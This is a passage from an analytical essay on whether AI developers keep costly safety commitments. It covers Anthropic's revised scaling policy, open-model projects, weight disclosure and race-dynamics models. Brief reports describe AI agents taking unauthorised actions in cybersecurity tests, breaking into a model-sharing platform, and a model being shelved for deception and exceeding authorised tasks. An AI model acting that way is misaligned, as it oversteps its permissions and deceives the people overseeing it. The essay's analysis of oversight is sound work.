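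Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". Those peers are about four months behind the best closed models on average, by an Epoch AI measure that Mozilla cites. Apertus's smaller model follows instructions better than any of the models the team compared it with, but the team knows that developers like itself are behind overall and publishes everything anyway. Its acknowledgement is direct evidence of that knowledge, which had to be assumed in the Eurovision study.

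Even so, Apertus is not a clear example of sacrificing success for openness, because much of its distance from the frontier comes from limited computing power. The Swiss team would have only a fraction of OpenAI's computing power even if it kept its data secret. Nobody has measured how much of the distance comes from its rules about data.

### Ai2 and the Olmo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has had more trouble keeping its place. Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen started it in 2014. Its Olmo language models, first released in 2024, come with their weights, data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). In *Olmo 3*, the announcement of its November 2025 flagship family, Ai2 promises that users can trace the models back to their training data.

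Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers should be able to examine the evidence behind a model instead of relying on its developer's assurances. In one example, researchers used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. They could not have done this with the weights alone.

This kind of research is possible even if Olmo is not the best model and no one else publishes their data. Ai2 resembles Portugal's broadcaster in this respect, but the comparison weakens if Olmo falls too far behind, because findings about a weak model may not apply to the models most people use.

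The Decoder reports that Ai2's money came first from Allen's company and then from his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that has stopped providing an overall annual budget and considers individual proposals instead. Ai2 also leads a project with $152 million in funding, $77 million from Nvidia and the rest from the US National Science Foundation, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). That money has to last five years, and Anthropic raised more than 500 times that total in its share sale.

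In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned to work on AI at the largest scale. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money. GeekWire later reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including Farhadi and the core of the Olmo team, had joined Microsoft.

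Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training (the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason), also left in 2026, but to keep working on open models. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes Olmo as "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size. He thinks fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been, and are falling further behind.

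As a non-profit, Ai2 had no shareholders who could make it close its models, but that status did not help it keep researchers who wanted more computing power than it could buy. A developer can therefore stay transparent and still lose the people who brought it attention.

Ai2 was still publishing in late 2026. In October it released Olmo-core 3, open code for training large models, according to its news page. On 30 November it released Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. In the announcement, Ai2 said that its commitment to accessible research was unchanged and that it is "not here to make profits". A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model. But Olmicro is a research tool rather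 than a successor to Olmo 3, so the difference does not prove that Ai2 has given up on larger models.

Recent grants point towards narrower work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 will release the training code, so the project suits its values. But grants for particular projects will not pay for a general-purpose model near the frontier, and Ai2 may stay open mainly by competing in narrower areas instead.

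### Disclosure and open weights

One objection to treating openness as a safety practice is that it can be dangerous. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can block requests for help with a cyberattack and ban the people who make them. Once the weights are public, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing such requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

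Before release, the Apertus team tested whether its model would help with weapons, hacking and other dangers, and people must accept a usage policy before they download it. This requirement may deter some misuse but can't prevent it. The danger is smaller when a model is far from the frontier, because it adds less to what people can already do. A frontier developer that copied Apertus would take a much larger risk. American policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

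This objection concerns weights, and a developer can disclose a great deal without publishing them. Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the weights. Releasing weights earns only one of the 100 points in the Index. Writer kept its weights private and scored 72, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published theirs and scored 32 and 26. Developers that publish their weights average 50 points, compared with 35 for the others, but without IBM the average for those that publish falls to 39.

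Disclosure can also create risks. Google told the researchers that details of its training data might help attackers corrupt that data, and that exact figures for computing power might help others reverse-engineer its models. These concerns are plausible, but Google also cited its trade secrets, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters more. Yet both Google and Anthropic disclose how they protect their weights from theft, which one might have expected them to keep secret.

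The security argument is even weaker for safety test results, provided the developer leaves out details that would help someone cause harm. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI did this while keeping their weights private. A developer worried about misuse can do the same, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, without losing much transparency on the questions that matter most for safety.

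## Developers that made costly safety commitments

A developer gives up some secrecy by publishing its safety tests, but stopping work on a model takes time, which is usually worth far more. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop work on a model if it had to. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having paused under it, and nine months later it delayed its next model. Someone who relied on the company's written policy would have predicted neither the withdrawal nor the delay.

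### The promise of 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the levels for more dangerous models largely blank, to fill in later.

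Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's commitment had exceptions from the start. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and point out that it made all the commitments conditional in principle. They also say Anthropic failed to correct the impression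 that its promise was binding.

Keeping the promise first became expensive in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. When announcing the third version of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced these safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". It also said that its tests often could not determine whether a model had passed a threshold, and that it had applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

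In the same month, Anthropic made the standard slightly easier to meet. An update that took effect on 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable, but a company can keep its promise more easily if it can edit the standard just before applying it. Applying ASL-3 shows that Anthropic would accept a moderate burden, but it is little evidence of what the company would have done if the safeguards had taken a year to build.

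### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw little point in the company binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

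The company gave three other reasons in its announcement:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them did not prove that a model was dangerous. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were out before the results came in.
- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
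- It could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which calls the strictest standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said that this would have undermined the point of the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

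The main reason concerns the fourth premise of the argument, that an entrant can achieve what it values whether or not others do the same. Under the old policy, Anthropic seemed to want to keep the risk from its own models low, which it could do alone. The new policy says that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Similarly, if Portugal's broadcaster announced that its real aim was for Europe to hear less English, one song in Portuguese would do very little to achieve that, and the broadcaster would want to know what the other countries planned to sing.

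A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic had more money to lose. Its revenue had grown so much that a pause would have cost far more in 2026 than in 2023. In the simple model, a larger prize is enough to make an entrant drop a practice that it values as much as before. A company that changed its rule to protect its revenue could have given the same reasons that Anthropic gave. Both explanations may be true, and the announcement doesn't help to tell them apart, because Anthropic changed the rule before it had to choose between obeying it and losing customers.

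### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, still contains promises that do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its most capable internal models as well as those it sells. It will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns, and about once a year it will pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's procedures.

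Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to have an internal method that was at least as good as its paid outside hackers at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards.

Appendix A contains the conditional commitments, two of which rely on the term "highly capable." The term refers to the policy's threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. This doubling must plausibly be due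 largely to automation and seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
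| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

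Anthropic has promised to delay if it is far ahead or if all its serious rivals are careful. It changed the policy because of a different situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor, in which Appendix A does not require it to delay. The policy does say the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. A broadcaster with a similar policy would promise to enter a song in Portuguese if it was certain to win anyway, or if every strong rival also sang in its own language.

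The second situation becomes rarer as the number of competitors grows, because just one that can't make a strong safety argument is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of being able to make one, independently of the others. The chance that all of them can is about 51% with three competitors (0.8³) and about 33% with five.

The new policy also changes what Anthropic does when the evidence is poor, which matters even more. Under the old policy, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Most developers disclose too little for anyone to be sure how careful they are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition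 is met. When it cannot tell, its default is now to carry on with the weaker safeguards rather than keep strict ones.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether a condition holds. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it is a weaker check than it may appear.

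### The case for and against the change

Chris Painter, the director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, liked Anthropic's emphasis on risk reports and on safety plans that outsiders can check. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits justifies one small step after another. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods of controlling risk were not keeping up with the technology.

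Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A pause by a leading developer would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and a report admitting high risks while the company carries on will not have the same effect. They worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them too, without adopting its new reports. They also thought that Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing very capable models.

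They viewed dropping the promise more favourably when they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they thought the world lost less than it seemed to.

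Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but it poses a problem for forecasting what developers will do. If well-informed observers already doubted the promise in 2025, its presence in the policy was never good evidence of what Anthropic would do. The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment seldom abandoned an answer they had written down, but they did not stand to gain billions of dollars by changing it. Written commitments may still make a reversal harder. Anthropic had to explain itself in public and lost some people's trust, as Williams and Freund report, but it evidently thought the reversal was worth these consequences.

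### The threshold comes into view

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was close to the threshold on which the stronger conditional commitments depend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the confidential version of the Risk Report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of two in the policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

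On 9 November, in its published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. The next day, it stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

This early declaration fits Williams and Freund's claim that heavy consequences discourage honesty. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant an automatic pause, Anthropic announced that it had crossed it, although its existing models had not yet clearly done so. However, a company selling shares can be sued for leaving important facts out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers may have influenced the timing more than its safety policy did.

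It isn't clear that Appendix A now requires anything. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". According to its chief executive, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon reach the same point. The second promise would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that every such competitor is careful.

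### What Anthropic did alone in 2026

Anthropic had already paused some of its work in the summer, after its AI agents took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Because these steps were responses to an embarrassing failure, a company that cared only about its reputation might have taken similar ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions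 to slow down.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic accepted them without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had begun work by November.

Anthropic shared extensive confidential data with METR for a separate investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a respectable safety reason, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead.

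The steps that Amodei announced on 30 November came closer to what the company had once promised:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports. The pause covers new models and does not withdraw the ones already on sale.
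- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also noted that the company had about $131 billion in hand before its share sale. It could easily afford the six-week delay, which may therefore reflect its wealth as much as its convictions.

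Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted it and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes a much smaller effect on the world. The AI Futures Project, his forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

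Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic may start its next large training run six weeks late, but its other research and everyone else's continue in the meantime. If the estimate is roughly correct, the company's 42-day delay gave the world about two to three extra days, or 5% to 7% of that time. A practice can thus change an entrant's own conduct much more than it changes the whole field. However, the estimate does not measure how well the delay served Anthropic's stated purpose. A model that is harder to steal and better aligned may justify a six-week delay even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

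The 14-day wait may have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if it continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently support the first. Gould and Bostock say the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

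Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long, so even when the company acts unilaterally, it does less than it would alongside other developers.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend its computing power on later stages anyway. Outsiders who don't know the original schedule can't rule this out, though embedded evaluators presumably could. One commenter thought an employee would expose a sham, which is plausible because many people joined the company for its safety mission.

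Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but these shares would probably have fallen if a six-week delay had looked like a serious handicap. The title of Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is an accusation, but in the simple model every entrant keeps only the practices it values more than what it loses by keeping them. The accusation is damaging only because Anthropic's 2023 promise seemed to hold no matter what the company stood to lose.

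Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also unconvinced by Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice.

### Military uses at Anthropic and Google

In the week it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment. The US Defense Department, which had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales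 to other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic's stated reasons for weakening its safety policy, the RSP, don't link the change to the Pentagon's pressure, though Engadget's headline does. The RSP covers catastrophic risks, while the department was objecting to limits on use. Anthropic kept those limits and weakened a policy the department had not asked it to change, which would have been a poor way to please the department.

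The fourth premise helps explain the difference between the two commitments. A company that does not want its own model to select human targets gets what it wants by refusing, even if a rival agrees. OpenAI did reach its own agreement with the department almost at once, and said the agreement contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal is probably the closest thing in AI to a French song at Eurovision, because the company knew it would be punished and kept its limits anyway. The refusal also won Anthropic public sympathy, and its app briefly topped the download charts, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

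Google's record shows that a developer may withdraw a promise about its own conduct even when it can afford to keep it. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It could have kept this promise whatever others did, and its advertising profits could have paid for it indefinitely, but it removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote at the time of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

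Perhaps Google never valued the promise much and made it to calm its staff. In the model with a penalty for dropping an attribute, Google would keep the promise while its employees could make trouble over it and drop it once they had less power. Its leaders may also have changed their minds about the military, as they suggested. Either way, the seven years Google kept the promise were poor evidence that it would continue to keep it.

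### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI made its safeguards explicitly conditional ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Like the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, this provision starts from strict safeguards and lets the company relax them, though with more publicity than Anthropic's footnote received.

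OpenAI held back a model despite having a conditional policy. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without a new flagship for several weeks at most.

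Customers do not want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so commercial caution could have led to the same decision. The case resembles IBM's transparency, which its customers pay for. Commercial caution could also explain OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning over the summer, which Axios reports. The pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and any company would have wanted to prevent another break-in.

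In the longer term, OpenAI, like Anthropic, prefers limits that apply to all developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think his proposal would help but companies could game the proposed measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

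Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, made a smaller sacrifice that is easier to measure. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

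Leaving material out of training suits a company that publishes its weights, because the company cannot monitor users or block their requests after release. The omission is also hard to reverse cheaply. Moonshot cannot quietly add the missing material to a model it has already published, though others could train the model on it.

### Comparing the commitments

The table lists the main commitments and decisions, and what the developer is known to have given up for each. "Enforce" here means to make the developer keep the practice, not just to complain.

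| Practice | Cost to the developer | Who could enforce it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate (2023) | None incurred; potentially very large | Its board | Withdrawn in February 2026, before any pause |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards (2025) | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic | Its board | Yes, after narrowing the security standard |
| Anthropic: conditional commitments (2026) | None known | Its board, which also judges the conditions | Not clearly tested |
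| Anthropic: embedded evaluators (2026) | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Its board; evaluators can report problems | Yes, so far |
| Anthropic: delay to pretraining (2026) | At least six weeks | Its board | Under way until January |
| Anthropic: pause in general releases (2026) | Lost sales, not published | Its board | Yes, since November |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait (2026) | Slower research | Its board; evaluators could check | Too early to tell |
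| Anthropic: limits on military use | Federal business and a contract worth up to $200 million | Its management, through contract terms | Yes, under pressure in early 2026 |
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Military contracts forgone | Its board | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| OpenAI: shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Several weeks without a new flagship | Its board | Yes; it released a successor instead |
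| Moonshot: less cyberattack material (2026) | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Nobody needs to for this model | Yes, in the published weights |

Nearly every practice depends on the company's leaders. Evaluators and employees can embarrass a developer that breaks a commitment, but they can't make it wait. Some governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law, which would change that column more than any other.

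The practices that developers kept mostly set them back by weeks or a few points on a test, while the two they withdrew were open-ended. A developer that promises to pause for as long as necessary, or to stay out of weapons for good, gives up more revenue as the market grows. Anthropic's limits on military use are the exception, because the company kept them without knowing how far the government would go in response.

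Eleven rows are too few to establish that pattern, and eight of them describe one company. The rows also aren't independent, because the same few executives made most of Anthropic's decisions, and some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's steps followed similar accidents in the same summer. The sample is also heavily biased toward restraint, because developers have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety but usually say nothing when they consider a delay and decide against it.

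These cases show that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks without immediately losing its investors, but not how often developers do so or how long one would hold out while a rival pulled ahead. To find out, we would need to see a company keep a safety practice for several years after losing the lead because of it, ideally under more than one chief executive. Most of the practices in the table are less than a year old, whereas the Eurovision countries have had decades of poor results in which to reconsider their refusal to sing in English.

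## Whether a developer should persist when rivals do not follow

A country that keeps singing in its own language after years of poor results harms nobody, and it gets the song it wanted whatever the other countries sing. The argument's fourth premise therefore holds easily in Eurovision. A developer that wants AI to be safe is in a harder position, because a rival's model could cause the disaster the developer is trying to prevent. Whether the developer ought to persist depends on how much its restraint lowers the total risk, and on whether its rivals respond by becoming more careful, less careful, or neither.

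### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution makes winning less likely. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

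Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, choose the same safety level s, and neither knows how capable either team is. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. A team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, where the probability of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no risk of disaster.

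With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster their formulas give when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
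| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More rivals and more hostility between them make the race more dangerous. So does knowing where each team stands, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. This is awkward for a developer that values transparency, since publishing its models' capabilities could make its rivals less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team does whatever suits it best, but we can also use their model to calculate what happens if one of the two uninformed teams in the example commits to complete safety. If the other team keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the probability of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

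But the other team has no reason to stay at 0.5. Because the careful team is so slow, the other team has room to take more precautions, and its best choice is now about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, and the probability of disaster falls to about 12%. A promise of complete safety therefore lowers the probability of disaster by 38 percentage points if the other team sees and believes it, but by only 6 if the other team ignores it.

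The model makes two assumptions that favor the careful team. It holds capability constant, so the team doesn't lose staff or investors as its prospects get worse. It also assumes that the rival fears a disaster as much as anyone. A rival that doubted the danger would have much less reason to use the extra room for safety.

### When developers copy successful rivals

The teams in that model each work out their own best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better, as many Eurovision broadcasters do. The developers race in pairs for a final prize and earn smaller amounts along the way. Safe developers pay for their precautions and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

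Suppose the final prize is worth 100 and far outweighs anything earned on the way. Unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% chance of a setback. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. Because it finishes sooner, it also earns 1.5 times as much per unit of time, so its average payoff is 100 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 60.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
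|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 60 | 30 |

Each developer earns 50 if all are safe and 30 if all are unsafe. But a developer earns more by being unsafe, whether or not its rival is safe, so developers copy unsafe rivals until nobody is safe. Han and colleagues find that if unsafe developers are v times as fast as safe ones, all developers would do better if everyone were safe once the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/v. They also find that copying favours safe developers only once that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). When v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, copying leaves all developers worse off than if everyone were safe.

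How well safe developers do also depends on how many of them there are. If the chance of a setback is 70%, they earn more than unsafe developers only if they make up at least 82% of the field. If the chance is 80%, they need to make up only 43%. A lone safe developer earns nothing, however likely a setback is, because every rival it meets finishes first.

Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, much like a company with a conditional commitment. These developers do not change the thresholds in a short race. Safe developers do much better in a long race, where the final prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more. An unsafe developer loses those earnings whenever it is caught, so good inspection can make unsafe work rare.

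It is hard to say which kind of race AI developers are in. Companies that earn billions from each generation of models have a lot to lose before the race ends. But a company may believe it is in a short race, and behave accordingly, if it expects AI to take over AI research soon and thinks the first developer to reach that point will stay ahead.

In the basic model any developer may meet any other, and all of them are equally prominent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the developers on networks. Giving each developer the same four neighbours changes almost nothing. Unsafe work becomes much rarer when a few developers have many connections and most have few, as is common in real industries. Well-connected developers take part in more races and earn more in total, so others copy them, and in a short race they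 tend to be the safer ones. The benefit nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so being well connected helps to spread safety only if it also raises a developer's earnings.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a long race, converting a single developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make all the others safe. A short race required more, but still a small minority.

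These results are the best theoretical support for a prominent developer persisting. However, the permanently safe developers in the models cannot run out of money or change their minds, so Cimpeanu and colleagues assume what the argument's second and third premises have to establish. The AI frontier also has fewer than ten serious competitors, with no large group of smaller developers to win over one by one.

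### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies what happens when one developer slows down alone. In its model, three equal labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up before models reach each new level. At full speed, the labs use 50% of their computing power to improve capabilities and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

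A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all, but a lab that speeds up adds only its own third of the hazard and keeps the whole benefit of a better chance at the commercial prize. Labs deciding together would accept a month's delay to reduce their cumulative hazard by 0.0025, while a racing lab would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

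The table shows what happens when one lab spends less on capability research and the others choose their best response. The last column follows from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and the prize.

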